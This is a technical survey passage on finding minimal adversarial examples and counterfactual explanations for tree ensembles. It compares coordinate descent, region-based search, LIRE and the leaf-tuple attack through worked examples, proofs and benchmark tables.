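The attack selects a gain of 0.6 over one of 0.5, so it changes all ten stump features and reaches +0.5. Changing the two features in the deeper tree would have given the same score. Undoing unnecessary changes afterwards does not help, because restoring any one of the ten lowers the score to −0.1. With more stumps and a lower starting score, the number of features changed can exceed the number needed by any amount.

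The attack's answer is always optimal if it changes only one or two features. The first step checks every possible single-feature change, so if none of them flips the class, at least two features must change, and an answer that changes two is optimal. An answer that changes three or more may not be optimal, because the attack tests only the pairs that include its first choice.

The attack can also get stuck. For example, with tree A alone and the victim at (2, 2), the score is −1, and the only record is for moving x1 past 3, which changes the score by 0. No single change raises the score, although moving both features past 3 would raise it to +2. A program that accepts only improvements stops here and returns nothing. If the program instead accepts the best record even without a gain, it moves x1 past 3 and can then flip the class at the next step by moving x2 past 3.

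Accepting such moves is not a general solution. Consider a tree that tests three features in turn:

| Leaf | Condition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | x1 ≤ 3 | −1 |
| E2 | x1 > 3 and x2 ≤ 3 | −2 |
| E3 | x1 > 3, x2 > 3 and x3 ≤ 3 | −2 |
| E4 | x1 > 3, x2 > 3 and x3 > 3 | +2 |

From (2, 2, 2), the only record leads to E2 and lowers the score by 1. If the attack accepts this move, the best next move is back to E1, which raises the score by 1. The attack then moves x1 back and forth forever. An adversarial example exists just past (3, 3, 3), but to reach it the attack must first accept a lower score and then skip the move that restores it.

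The published loop ends only when the class flips, so it may never stop. A limit on the number of steps would make it stop, but it could still fail to find a flip. Finding an adversarial example is NP-hard in general, so unless P = NP, every polynomial-time attack will sometimes miss an adversarial example that exists.

The attack probably gets stuck less often on a large ensemble than on a single tree. Many trees test each important feature, so some change usually raises the total. It is harder to say how often the attack wastes changes, as it did with the ten stumps.

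Random restarts are one remedy for getting stuck. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) uses them in a similar search against malware detectors, most of which have binary features. The search optimises one randomly chosen feature at a time until no single change improves the objective, then repeats this from several random starting points. The objective combines the detector's score with a penalty for changing the original file, because a random start may otherwise lead to an adversarial example far from the original.

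### Fast, but by an unknown margin from the minimum

Kantchelian and colleagues say that this attack produces "good quality" adversarial examples, but they do not report an optimality ratio or compare its L0 distances with those of the exact solver.

In the early draft, the median image needed changes to 8 of its 784 pixels on the original boosted model, according to the exact solver. The attack must therefore take at least eight steps on a typical image, far beyond the two-feature range in which its answer is certain to be optimal. When the minimum distance is 8, each unnecessary pixel adds 12.5% to it.

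The draft also reports that the fast attack, which still used fixed step sizes, took less than a second per image. The exact solver took up to several hours on models that Kantchelian and colleagues had trained to resist L0 attacks. In the published version, the solver had not finished on a hardened model after a day. They gave the solver the fast attack's answer as a starting point and reported the best result after an hour. That result doesn't show how good the fast attack's answer was, because the solver may have improved it.

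Later comparisons leave the question open. Zhang and colleagues compared their attack with four other approximate attacks, but not with symbolic prediction, and they measured L1, L2 and L∞ rather than L0. They also tried a search that changes one feature at a time, but it starts from an adversarial example and works back towards the victim, so its results are weak evidence about a search that starts from the victim.

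The missing ratio matters less when the aim is to produce many adversarial examples quickly, because images that are adversarial but not minimal can still be useful for training. Kantchelian and colleagues used symbolic prediction to generate more than 11 million changed images while training one hardened model. But the attack is less informative as a measure of how fragile a model is, since it gives only an upper bound on the smallest change that fools the model, and how close that bound is remains unknown.

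### Flipping binary features

In many security applications, every feature is binary. A spam filter, for instance, may record only whether each word appears in an email. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) describes such a filter, which reduces more than 20,000 features to 500. The distance from a spam email to the nearest one that gets through is the smallest number of words the spammer has to add or remove.

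Binary features make the search simpler because each can change only by flipping, so there are no intervals to sort. Symbolic prediction reduces to one number per feature, the total score change from flipping it. The choice of distance also matters much less. If the values are 0 and 1, the L1 distance equals the number of flips and the L2 distance is its square root, so both rank adversarial examples in the same order as L0. The L∞ distance is 1 for every adversarial example, so it cannot rank them.

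Zhang and colleagues describe another team's heuristic for ensembles with binary features and binary tree outputs. It gives each feature an empirical weight and uses the weights to look for a small set of features to flip. In the white-box version, the attacker knows the trees that the weights are meant to reflect.

Weighting features only by the immediate gain from flipping them can miss useful ones. When every tree votes −1 or +1, a flip that changes one tree's vote raises the score by 2, and a flip that changes no vote leaves it the same, so many features tie and many have no immediate effect. If a tree changes its vote only when two particular words both flip, neither word has any effect alone. Both would get a weight of zero, even though they might be the best pair to flip.

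Weights can also go out of date as the attack proceeds. Suppose a forest has five trees that all vote negative, and the attacker needs three positive votes:

| Trees | What makes them vote positive |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | flipping word a or word b |
| 3 | flipping word c |
| 4 and 5 | flipping several other words together |

At the start, flipping word a or word b would gain two votes, and flipping word c would gain one. An attack that ranks the words only once makes three flips, in the order a, b, c. But after a is flipped, flipping b gains nothing, because trees 1 and 2 already vote positive. An attack that recalculates the gains after each flip chooses a and then c, reaching the minimum of two flips, but it needs another pass through the trees at every step.

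A linear spam filter has neither problem. Each word adds a fixed amount to the score regardless of the other words, so flipping the words with the largest effect first gives the exact minimum number of flips.

This is useful when comparing a forest with a linear support vector machine. If a heuristic gets an email past the forest with fewer flips than the linear model's exact minimum, the forest is more fragile on that email, even if the heuristic is crude.

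*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensemble Classifiers by Diversified Feature Selection* (2024) credits the work on binary trees and that of Kantchelian and colleagues with showing that tree ensembles can be easier to evade than either single support vector machines or ensembles of them.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the binary heuristic, also wrote an exact integer program for the same restricted problem. They report that it is about four times faster than the general MILP.

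Restricting the features to binary values means the MILP no longer has to keep different tests on the same feature consistent, since each feature has only one possible test. For 1,000 trees of depth 4 on 784 binary pixels, the number of variables for split outcomes falls from as many as 15,000 to at most 784. The program still has to choose a leaf in every tree. The worst-case difficulty also remains, because the 3-SAT proof by Kantchelian and colleagues uses only true-or-false variables and therefore covers binary features.

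A fourfold speedup makes an exact answer practical for somewhat larger forests, but a problem that takes the general solver four hours would still take about one hour. A heuristic is therefore still useful when an attacker needs many answers or the forest is large. The experiments of Zhang and colleagues do not show how close this heuristic comes to the minimum, because they cover only attacks that work on general trees.

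Converting ordinary features to binary ones does not extend the method to general models. The three-tree example has four thresholds, so converting it would give four binary features: x1 > 3, x1 > 8, x2 > 3 and x2 > 6. An attack that flipped only x1 > 8 would end at the invalid leaf tuple (A1, B2, C1) and wrongly report success.

Flipping both x1 tests gives a valid input, but the attack would count two changes even though only one feature changed. To handle such data correctly, it would need to group the tests on each feature, as symbolic prediction does with its intervals.

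## Searching the regions that contain training examples

Feature tweaking and coordinate descent both start at the victim and change it until the prediction flips, and both can fail to find an adversarial example. But the training data usually contain many inputs that the model already puts in the other class. Each of these is an adversarial example, though often a distant one. The region-based attack of Yang and colleagues starts from these inputs and uses the structure of the trees to find an adversarial example closer to the victim.

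### Dividing the input space into regions

Yang and colleagues wanted one attack that would work on several kinds of model, partly to test a defence that prunes the training data. They call a classifier (s, m)-decomposable if the input space can be divided into s convex regions, each defined by at most m linear constraints, so that the prediction is constant within each region.

A tree of depth D with L leaves is (L, D)-decomposable, because each leaf has one region and each split on the path to the leaf adds one constraint. In a forest of T such trees, a region is the set of inputs that reach a particular leaf in every tree. The forest has at most L^T regions, since each tree has L leaves to choose from, and each region has at most DT constraints, since each tree contributes at most D.

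Each region is the box of a valid leaf tuple. In the three-tree example, L is 3, D is 2 and T is 3, which gives a bound of 27 regions with six constraints each. Only eight regions exist, because only eight tuples are valid.

The exact version of the attack finds the closest point to the victim in every region where the model predicts another class, and returns the closest of these points. The model's regions cover the whole input space, so no closer adversarial example exists. Finding the closest point in a region is in general a small convex optimisation problem, but the regions of ordinary trees are boxes, so the attack can simply move each feature to the nearest value inside the box.

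The difficulty is still the number of regions, even without the empty ones. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, counted more than a million non-empty regions in random forests with a handful of fully grown trees.

### Visiting only the regions near training examples

The approximate version visits a fixed number of regions:

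1. Find the training examples closest to the victim whose labels differ from the victim's predicted class. For forests, Yang and colleagues use 100.
2. Run each example through the trees to find the region that contains it.
3. Find the point in each region that is closest to the victim.
4. Return the closest of these points.

Step 3 moves the input away from the training example without changing the input's predicted class. Suppose the model puts a training example z in a different class from the victim x, and let R be the region that contains z. Every input in R reaches the same leaves as z, so it has the same score and predicted class. The returned point lies in R, so the model classifies it differently from x.

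This argument depends on the model's prediction for z, but Yang and colleagues state it in terms of the training label. The two differ whenever the model misclassifies a training example. Suppose the training data for the three-tree example include the point (1, 1) with a positive label. The model predicts negative there, and the point is in the victim's region. The closest point in that region is the victim itself, at distance 0, so an attack that relied on the label would return the unchanged input as its best result.

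Such disagreements can be common. On three of the nine datasets in the experiments, the forests misclassified between 21% and 25% of the test inputs, although the share is probably lower on the training data. Choosing examples by the model's prediction instead of the label avoids the problem. This takes one pass of the training data through the model, and the attack can reuse the predictions for every later victim.

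### A run on the three-tree example

Suppose the training data contain two positive examples, (9, 7) and (6, 7), and the victim is again (2, 2). The model also predicts positive for both examples, so both regions are usable:

| Training example | Its L2 distance | Its region | Closest point (just past) | L2 distance of that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 7) | 8.60 | x1 > 8, x2 > 6 | (8, 6) | 7.21 |
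| (6, 7) | 6.40 | 3 < x1 ≤ 8, x2 > 6 | (3, 6) | **4.12** |

The attack returns the point just past (3, 6), at a distance of 4.12. This is closer than the training example itself, but the closest point that flips the prediction is just past (3, 3), at a distance of 1.41. That point lies in the region where x1 is between 3 and 8 and x2 is between 3 and 6, which the attack never searches because it contains no training example.

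The attack would find the minimum if the training data contained a single example anywhere in that region, such as (8, 5), even though (8, 5) is farther from the victim than (6, 7). But if the attack visited only one region, it would choose the one around (6, 7) and still return 4.12. The attack can therefore miss the best region either because the region contains no training examples or because its examples are too far from the victim for the attack to visit it.

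Results on another kind of model suggest that skipping empty regions increases the attack's distance more than limiting the search to nearby examples does. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. It is also decomposable, with one region around each training example, so no region is empty. On the nine datasets, the approximate attack's average distance on this classifier was at most about 4% above the exact minimum, so limiting the search to nearby examples adds little distance there. It may add more in a forest, where a long box can extend close to the victim even if its training example is far away.

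### Results on forests

Yang and colleagues compared the approximate attack with a black-box attack on random forests, using the same nine datasets and setup as their single-tree tests. The table gives the average L∞ distances.

| Dataset | Features | Region-based attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfmoon | 2 | **0.149** | 0.182 |
| fourclass | 2 | **0.133** | 0.159 |
| diabetes | 8 | 0.184 | **0.181** |
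| cancer | 10 | **0.383** | 0.451 |
| australian | 14 | 0.446 | **0.364** |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0 vs 6 | 25 | **0.188** | 0.206 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 vs 5 | 25 | 0.246 | **0.188** |
| MNIST, 1 vs 7 | 25 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| covtype | 54 | **0.214** | 0.233 |

Yang and colleagues count five wins and four losses for their region-based attack against the black-box attack, although the two tie on MNIST to three decimal places. None of the wins is large, and on two datasets the region-based attack's changes are more than 20% larger than the black-box attack's. Exact attacks were too slow on these forests, so neither attack's optimality ratio is known.

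### Results against the exact minimum

Zhang and colleagues supplied the missing comparison when they tested their leaf-tuple attack. They ran the approximate region-based attack on boosted models, alongside the exact solver. These are the average L∞ distances, in order of the optimality ratio:

| Dataset | Training rows | Features | Region-based attack | Exact minimum | Ratio | Seconds per input |
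|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 546 | 10 | 0.247 | 0.222 | 1.1 | 0.0008 |
| diabetes | 614 | 8 | 0.113 | 0.056 | 2.0 | 0.0009 |
| ijcnn | 49,990 | 22 | 0.074 | 0.031 | 2.4 | 0.02 |
| covtype | 400,000 | 54 | 0.086 | 0.028 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| MNIST, 2 vs 6 | 11,876 | 784 | 0.963 | 0.065 | 15 | 0.16 |
| HIGGS | 10.5 million | 28 | 0.099 | 0.004 | 25 | 55 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | 0.607 | 0.013 | 47 | 5.6 |
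| webspam | 300,000 | 254 | 0.051 | 0.0008 | 64 | 0.7 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | 0.983 | 0.014 | 70 | 4.1 |

Of the five approximate attacks, this one ranked second on the breast-cancer dataset and last on the other eight datasets. Two of the attacks that beat it have access only to the model's predicted class.

On MNIST, the average largest change to a pixel is 0.983 out of a possible 1, while the exact minimum is less than four of the 256 grey levels. The model has 400 trees, each up to eight levels deep, so up to 3,200 constraints define a region, or about four per pixel. Such a region fits tightly around one training image, so the victim has to resemble that image at nearly every pixel the trees test to enter it. Two images of different digits almost always have some pixel that is black in one and white in the other, so the largest change is close to 1.

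The L∞ distance understates the problem because it ignores how many pixels change. Under L1, the attack's average distance on MNIST is 46.5, about 225 times the minimum of 0.207.

The breast-cancer model has only four trees, so at most 24 constraints define a region. The regions are large, and a few hundred examples fall in many of the ones that matter. The earlier tests also avoided the worst case because they used compressed images, where the victim had to match a training example on at most 25 features instead of 784.

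More training data doesn't solve the problem if the model is large. HIGGS has 10.5 million training rows and only 28 features, but the 300 trees of the model trained on it can place up to 2,400 constraints on a region, or about 86 per feature. The regions are probably so small that their closest points are hardly closer to the victim than the training examples inside them.

The size of the training set also explains why the attack took 55 seconds per input on HIGGS. The attack searches the training data for each victim's nearest examples, so its running time grows with the number of rows. Most attacks on trees do not use the training data. The attack was still much faster than the exact solver, which took 52 minutes per input.

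The ratio also depends on how the model was trained. On MNIST, it falls from 70 to about 2.6 when the model is trained to resist attacks, mainly because the minimum distance rises from 0.014 to 0.270. The distance found by the attack also falls, from 0.983 to 0.690.

### Live-region search

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada apply the same restriction to counterfactual explanations. They call a region "live" if it contains at least one example from the available data, and name their method LIRE, for live region search. Unlike the earlier attack, LIRE searches every live region of the wanted class instead of those around the 100 nearest examples, determines each region's class from the model's prediction instead of the training label, and computes all the regions in advance.

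LIRE first runs each training example through every tree once and stores the lower and upper limits of its box. For each query, it calculates the distance from the input to every stored box of the wanted class and chooses the closest box. This is a nearest-neighbour search with boxes in place of points. Two large arrays hold all the limits, so the search is fast and doesn't go back to the trees.

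The number of live regions cannot exceed the number of examples. In the forests that Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada tested, it reached that limit after only a few trees, so nearly every example had its own region. Adding more trees after that makes the preparation longer but barely changes the number of regions to search.

On an MNIST forest of 100 fully grown trees, a query took about 0.2 seconds on one processor core. On a dataset with 2,400 features and a forest of 1,000 trees, it took 1.3 seconds. OCEAN, an exact MILP-based solver, exceeded the 500-second limit on both.

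OCEAN did finish on three smaller datasets, each with a forest of 100 trees. The comparison covers only ten inputs per dataset. The last column is the ratio of the average L2 distances:

| Dataset | Features | LIRE time | OCEAN time | LIRE's distance / minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast cancer | 9 | under 1 ms | 2.1 s | 2.1 |
| climate | 18 | under 1 ms | 3.3 s | 2.1 |
| spambase | 57 | 6 ms | 76 s | 11 |

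On spambase, feature tweaking found changes about half as large as LIRE's, but it took about 90 seconds per input. On MNIST, it found no valid change for any of the ten inputs. LIRE always finds a valid change if the model assigns at least one example to the target class.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada also compared LIRE with returning the closest example of the wanted class unchanged. On MNIST, this example was 1.41 times as far from the victim as LIRE's result under L2, so moving to the near edge of the box removed less than a third of the distance. This fits the explanation that boxes on MNIST are tight. On the dataset with 2,400 features, the example was 27 times as far away under L1 with a forest of 100 trees. Many of those features probably matter little to the trees, so LIRE can leave them at the victim's values.

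### Are the results more realistic?

An adversarial example only has to flip the prediction, but a counterfactual explanation should also describe something that could exist. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada argue that live regions help because they lie where the data are. On this view, LIRE exactly solves a different problem, finding the closest change that stays in populated parts of the input space. In one of their image examples, LIRE turns a 1 into a 4 by adding a horizontal stroke, while a closer solution outside the live regions looks less like a real digit.

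The argument has a gap because LIRE returns the point of the box closest to the victim, which can be far from the training example that made the box live. This point takes some values from the victim and others from the box's edges, a combination that may not occur in any real input. In the three-tree example, the returned point just past (3, 6) has an x1 of about 3, while the training example in that region has an x1 of 6. The argument is more convincing for tight boxes, but they also produce larger changes.

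The evidence is mainly example images, and not everyone accepts the interpretation. *Counterfactual Explanations for Cautious Random Forests* (Zhang, Quost and Masson, 2026) compares methods by several criteria and lists LIRE among those that do not consider plausibility.

### When live regions are enough

In their work on counterfactual maps, Khouna and colleagues compared LIRE with the exact minimum on five datasets, using random forests of 100 depth-five trees and 1,000 queries per forest. They found no official code for LIRE, so they wrote their own version from the published description.

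The number of nodes in their exact method's search index is a rough guide to how finely the forest divides the input space. Dividing it by the number of examples gives an idea of how much of the space the examples leave uncovered:

| Dataset | Examples | Index nodes | Nodes per example | LIRE's distance / minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,907 | 280 | 0.04 | 1.1 |
| FICO | 10,459 | 4,790 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
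| breast cancer | 683 | 2.5 million | 3,600 | 2.3 |
| Pima diabetes | 768 | 4.5 million | 5,900 | 2.4 |
| Seeds | 210 | 1.6 million | 7,800 | 3.4 |

The ratio rises with the number of nodes per example. COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, has only categorical and binary features, so the trees have few distinct places to split. Thousands of examples can cover most of the resulting regions, and LIRE comes close to the minimum. Seeds has seven numerical features and only 210 examples, so nearly all its regions are empty. The ratio also tends to be higher for larger forests. On Seeds it rose from 2.5 with five trees to 3.4 with 20, then stayed there up to 100 trees.

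This limits how useful LIRE is on forests of this size. It is most accurate when there are few regions, but exact search is also fast then. For 1,000 queries on COMPAS, including preparation, the exact index took 1.6 seconds and LIRE took 3.2. On FICO, a credit dataset, the times were 18.5 and 56.6 seconds. On the other three datasets LIRE was much faster, at 3 to 18 seconds compared with roughly 2 to 10 minutes, but its changes were two to three times as large as necessary. LIRE is still clearly useful on forests with hundreds of fully grown trees, where extracting all the regions may be impractical. How far its changes exceed the minimum on those forests is mostly unmeasured.

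Recent methods relax the restriction in different ways. In *Efficient and Effective Counterfactual Explanations for Random Forests*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) test their method, EECE, on 15 datasets. According to Khouna and colleagues, EECE improves on feature tweaking by using the structure of the whole forest to decide which changes to try first, and it uses live regions to make sure it finds a valid answer.

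The method for cautious random forests does not restrict its search to live regions. These forests can decline to choose between two classes, and the method looks for the smallest change to an input that leads to a definite answer. It cuts each feature's range at every threshold in the forest, as in the nine-region grid of the three-tree example. It then searches the grid with branch and bound, which skips groups of regions that cannot contain a closer solution.

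A much simpler improvement is to take the answer from a live region and undo any unnecessary changes. Khouna and colleagues give an example from the breast-cancer data, where nine features have scores from 1 to 10. The smallest change that turns one benign prediction into a malignant one raises only the bare-nuclei score, from 4 to 5. LIRE's answer also raises three other scores, for a total of 6 points instead of 1. Restoring those three scores would give the smallest change. In the three-tree example, lowering x2 from just past 6 to just past 3 would also reach the minimum and keep the prediction positive, but it requires leaving the region where the search ended.

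## Changing one leaf at a time: the leaf-tuple attack

Like live-region search, the leaf-tuple attack of Zhang and colleagues starts from an input that already flips the prediction, but it then moves from region to region towards the victim:

1. Find the leaf tuple of the starting input.
2. List the neighbouring tuples, and discard those that the model puts in the victim's class.
3. Among the rest, find the tuple whose box comes closest to the victim.
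4. If that box is closer than the current one, move to it and go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop and return the point of the current box that is closest to the victim.

If C is the current tuple and x the victim, one move is

C_new = argmin dist(C′, x) over all neighbours C′ of C, subject to sign f(C′) ≠ sign f(x).

Here dist(C′, x) is the distance from the victim to the closest point in the tuple's box, and f(C′) is the sum of the tuple's leaf values.

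The attack keeps a valid adversarial example at every step, so a user can stop it at any time and use the result. Unlike coordinate descent, it cannot loop forever, because each move shortens the distance and the number of tuples is finite. Under L∞, the number of moves cannot exceed the number of splits in the model, since the largest change always equals the gap between the victim's value and some threshold. L1 and L2 have no such simple limit.

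### Which tuples are neighbours

Two valid tuples are neighbours if they have different leaves in exactly one tree. Chen and colleagues represent this as a graph in which every leaf of every tree is a dot, and two dots are joined if their leaves' boxes overlap. A valid tuple is a set of dots, one per tree, that are all joined to each other. The attack moves to a neighbour by swapping one dot for another from the same tree.

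Testing whether a new tuple is valid takes one comparison, instead of the many pairwise box comparisons normally needed. The leaves that stay the same already have a region in common, so the new tuple is valid if the new leaf's box overlaps that region.

In the three-tree example, the tuple (A3, B2, C2) contains the point (9, 7). Without tree B, leaves A3 and C2 share the region x1 > 3, x2 > 6. Leaf B1 requires x1 ≤ 8, which overlaps this region, so (A3, B1, C2) is a neighbour. Without tree A, leaves B2 and C2 share the region x1 > 8, x2 > 6. Leaf A1 requires x1 ≤ 3 and leaf A2 requires x2 ≤ 3. Neither overlaps the region, so no neighbour differs in tree A.

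Boxes that only touch do not overlap, because each box includes its upper limit on a feature but not its lower one.

### Why not change one feature at a time?

A simpler search would push the current point out through each side of its box in turn. A box has two sides per feature, so with n features there are at most 2n moves to check. But this search gets stuck easily, even on a single tree:

| Leaf | Condition | Value | Closest point to (2, 2) | Distance |
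|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | x1 ≤ 5 and x2 ≤ 3 | −1 | (2, 2) | 0 |
| F2 | x1 ≤ 5 and x2 > 3 | +1 | (2, just past 3) | 1 |
| F3 | x1 > 5 | +1 | (just past 5, 2) | 3 |

Suppose the victim is (2, 2) and the current point is just past (5, 2), in leaf F3. Changing a single feature doesn't help. Lowering x1 moves the point into F1, which has the victim's class, and changing x2 only adds to the distance, because x2 already has the victim's value.

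Switching from F3 to F2 lowers x1 to 2 and raises x2 just past 3. This reduces the distance from 3 to 1, the minimum. A leaf at depth J can limit up to J features, so changing one leaf can adjust several features at once.

The same corner can also stop black-box attacks that follow the edge of the misclassified region in small steps. To get from (5, 2) to (2, 3), such an attack must first move to the corner at (5, 3), which raises the L1 distance from 3 to 4. Zhang and colleagues draw a three-tree example in which these attacks stop for this reason. A leaf change moves directly to the other side without passing through the points in between.

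At the other extreme, an attack could try every other leaf in every tree without checking validity first. For each leaf, it would change whichever features of the current point fail the leaf's conditions, then run the result through the whole ensemble. This resembles feature tweaking but starts from an adversarial example instead of the victim. With K trees of depth J, one round takes time proportional to K · 2^J · KJ, which is about 330 million operations for 400 trees of depth 8. The leaf-tuple attack is far faster, and in tests by Zhang and colleagues its changes were only moderately larger.

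### Only some trees can bring the input closer

The attack needs to look for neighbours in only some of the trees. The current point is the point in the current box that is closest to the victim. On each feature where it still differs from the victim, the edge of some tree's leaf box stops it from moving closer. Zhang and colleagues call a tree a "bound tree" if the current point lies on the edge of that tree's current leaf box.

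Their Theorem 2 states that every neighbour closer to the victim differs from the current tuple in a bound tree. The proof follows the current point on one feature:

1. Suppose a neighbour is closer to the victim. Its closest point must then be closer than the current point on at least one feature.
2. On that feature, the current point cannot already have the victim's value. It must lie at the limit of the current box that faces the victim.
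3. The current box is the overlap of K leaf boxes, so this limit comes from the leaf of at least one tree. That tree is a bound tree.
4. The neighbour's closest point lies beyond the limit, outside that leaf's box. The neighbour must therefore have a different leaf in that tree.
5. A neighbour differs in only one tree, so this is the one.

If no two trees share a threshold, only one tree blocks each feature. The number of trees worth searching is then at most the number of features that still differ from the victim's, and it tends to shrink as the attack restores features to their original values.

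Zhang and colleagues prove the theorem for L1, L2 and L∞. The argument also works for L0, because the number of changed features can fall only if at least one feature returns to the victim's value.

### One iteration and what it costs

The attack keeps the boxes of the K current leaves in memory. For each feature, it stores a sorted list of the boxes' lower limits and another of their upper limits. The highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit for each feature define the current box, which is the intersection of the K leaf boxes. A leaf at depth J limits at most J features, so adding or removing its box changes only those features' lists.

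Here are the steps, with their costs up to constant factors, for K trees of depth J and n features:

| Step | How often | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Build the sorted lists | once per start | KJ log K |
| Find the bound trees from the tightest limits | every iteration | n log K |
| Take one tree's box out of the lists | every bound tree | J log K |
| Walk down that tree to find the leaves that fit | every bound tree | up to 2^J |
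| Compute the new score | every neighbour | 1 |
| Compute the new distance | every adversarial neighbour | J |
| Replace the old leaf's box with the new one | every move | J log K |

Removing a tree's box from the lists leaves the region that the other K − 1 leaves share. The attack then walks down the tree from the root, following only the branches that overlap this region. Every leaf it reaches, apart from the current one, gives a valid neighbour.

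The attack computes the new score by subtracting the old leaf's value and adding the new leaf's, without running an input through the ensemble. The distance is also quick to update, because changing a leaf can affect only the features that the old or new leaf limits. For L1 and L2, the attack can subtract those features' old contributions and add the new ones. Subtraction does not work for L∞, which is a maximum, but a sorted list of the changes would also allow a quick update.

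The walk down each tree is usually short. If k of the tree's thresholds fall inside the region that the other leaves share, Zhang and colleagues show that the tree gives at most

2^min(k, J) − 1

neighbours. The k thresholds can cut the region into at most 2^k pieces, the tree has at most 2^J leaves, and one of them is the current leaf. In a large ensemble, the shared region is the overlap of hundreds of boxes, so it is small and few thresholds cut it.

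In the three-tree example, leaves B1 and C2 of the tuple (A3, B1, C2) share the region x1 ≤ 8, x2 > 6. Tree A has thresholds at 3 on both x1 and x2, but only the x1 threshold cuts this region. So k is 1, and tree A gives at most one neighbour, A1.

Even without this saving, an iteration on 400 trees of depth 8 would visit at most about 100,000 leaves. Zhang and colleagues measured the actual number of neighbours and found it comparable to the number of steps needed to run one input through the model.

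### A run that reaches the minimum

Suppose the attack starts from (9, 7), with the victim at (2, 2) and distance measured by L2. The starting tuple is (A3, B2, C2), and the closest point in its box is just past (8, 6), at a distance of 7.21. The table lists the neighbours in the bound trees at each iteration:

| Iteration | Leaf change | Score | Closest point (just past) | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
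| 1 | B2 to B1 | +2 | (3, 6) | 4.12 | chosen |
| 1 | C2 to C1 | +3.5 | (8, 3) | 6.08 | |
| 2 | A3 to A1 | −1 | (2, 6) | 4 | wrong class |
| 2 | C2 to C1 | +1 | (3, 3) | 1.41 | chosen |
| 3 | A3 to A1 | −2 | (2, 2) | 0 | wrong class |
| 3 | A3 to A2 | −2 | (3, 2) | 1 | wrong class |

("Wrong class" means the victim's own class, so the input is not adversarial.)

In the first iteration, tree A is not a bound tree, because its thresholds at 3 are well below the current point's coordinates. Trees B and C each give one neighbour. The attack switches to B1, which lets x1 fall from 8 to 3. In the second iteration, it switches to C1, which lets x2 fall from 6 to 3.

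In the third iteration, only tree A keeps the input from moving closer to the victim. Switching to either of its other two leaves would reduce the distance but return the input to the victim's class, so the attack stops at a distance of 1.41, which is the true minimum.

The region-based attack stopped at 4.12 because the best region had no training example. The leaf-tuple attack does not need one there.

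### A run that gets stuck

Now suppose the attack starts just past (8, 2). The tuple is (A2, B2, C1), its score is +0.5, and the distance is 6. Two leaf changes would reach the minimum, but neither works alone:

| Leaf change | Score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| none | +0.5 | 6 |
| B2 to B1 | −2 | 1 |
| A2 to A3 | +3.5 | 6.08 |
| both | +1 | 1.41 |

Changing the leaf in tree B brings the input much closer to the victim but lowers the score by 2.5 points, which returns the input to the victim's class. Changing the leaf in tree A raises the score by 3 points but increases the distance slightly, from 6 to 6.08. The attack accepts only tuples that are both adversarial and closer, so it stops at a distance of 6, more than four times the minimum.

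The attack never examines tree A here because tree B is the only bound tree. Theorem 2 still holds because it covers only neighbours that differ in one tree. The slower search that tries every leaf would also get stuck here. When it targets leaf A3, it keeps x1 just past 8 because A3 allows that value.

Coordinate descent returns this point, so running the leaf-tuple attack on its answer would not improve it. Feature tweaking, however, finds the minimum directly by moving the victim into leaf A3.

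### What the stopping point guarantees

When the attack stops, no neighbour of its result is both adversarial and closer to the victim. Zhang and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee in their Theorem 3, which covers all the leaves that appear in the closer neighbours, whatever class those neighbours have. No valid tuple made from these leaves is both adversarial and closer to the victim than the attack's result, even if it differs from the result in many trees.

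This is because leaf values add up. Suppose the final score is +1, and two different leaf changes each bring the input closer to the victim but lower the score by 2. Either change alone gives −1, which returns the input to the victim's class, and making both gives −3, so combining them doesn't help.

The general proof is by contradiction. Suppose the attack returns a tuple R but a better tuple S exists. As in the example, let the victim's score be negative, so adversarial tuples have positive scores.

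1. For each tree in which R and S have different leaves, compute the gain, which is the value of S's leaf minus the value of R's leaf. Pick the tree with the largest gain.
2. Let T be the tuple R with only this tree's leaf changed to S's leaf.
3. S uses only the collected leaves, so the new leaf appears in some closer neighbour of R. That neighbour has only one leaf that R lacks, so it must be T. Therefore T is valid and closer to the victim than R.
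4. If the largest gain is zero or more, T's score is at least R's score, which is positive.
5. If the largest gain is negative, every other gain is negative too. S's score is R's score plus all the gains, and T's score is R's score plus only the largest. T's score is therefore at least as high as S's, which is positive.
6. Either way, T is an adversarial neighbour closer than R. The attack would have moved to it instead of stopping.

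The first step of the published proof has a small gap. It picks from all K trees, including those where R and S have the same leaf. If the gain is negative for every tree where the leaves differ, it picks a tree where they match, which has a gain of zero, and T is then the same as R. Picking only from trees where the leaves differ closes the gap.

The argument never uses S's distance from the victim. It therefore rules out every other adversarial combination of the collected leaves, near or far.

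The theorem gives no guarantee about leaves outside this collection. At the stuck point, the only closer neighbour is (A2, B1, C1), so the collected leaves are A2, B1 and C1. The best tuple needs A3, which appears only in a neighbour farther away. A useful leaf can also be missing because it conflicts with one of the current leaves and fits only after another tree has changed.

The theorem also doesn't limit how far the result can be from the minimum. If tree B's threshold were 800 instead of 8, the attack would get stuck at a distance of 798, while the minimum would still be 1.41.

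### Changing more leaves at once

The attack would not get stuck in this example if it could change two trees at once, because it would go directly from (A2, B2, C1) to (A3, B1, C1). Zhang and colleagues define neighbourhoods for any number of changed trees, but the efficient algorithm works only for one changed tree.

With 400 trees of up to 256 leaves each, there are at most 102,000 ways to change one leaf but about 5 billion ways to change two. The bound trees also narrow the search less when two leaves change, because at least one of the changed trees must be a bound tree but the other can be any tree, such as tree A in the stuck example.

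To estimate how wide a neighbourhood the attack would need to reach the exact solver's result, Zhang and colleagues take the leaves that differ between the two results and change them, in random order, from the attack's choice to the solver's. If an intermediate tuple is invalid, not adversarial or no closer to the victim, they add more leaf changes to the same step until the tuple meets all three conditions. The size of the largest step is the number of trees that had to change together in that order. They repeat this for 200 random orders and keep the smallest number.

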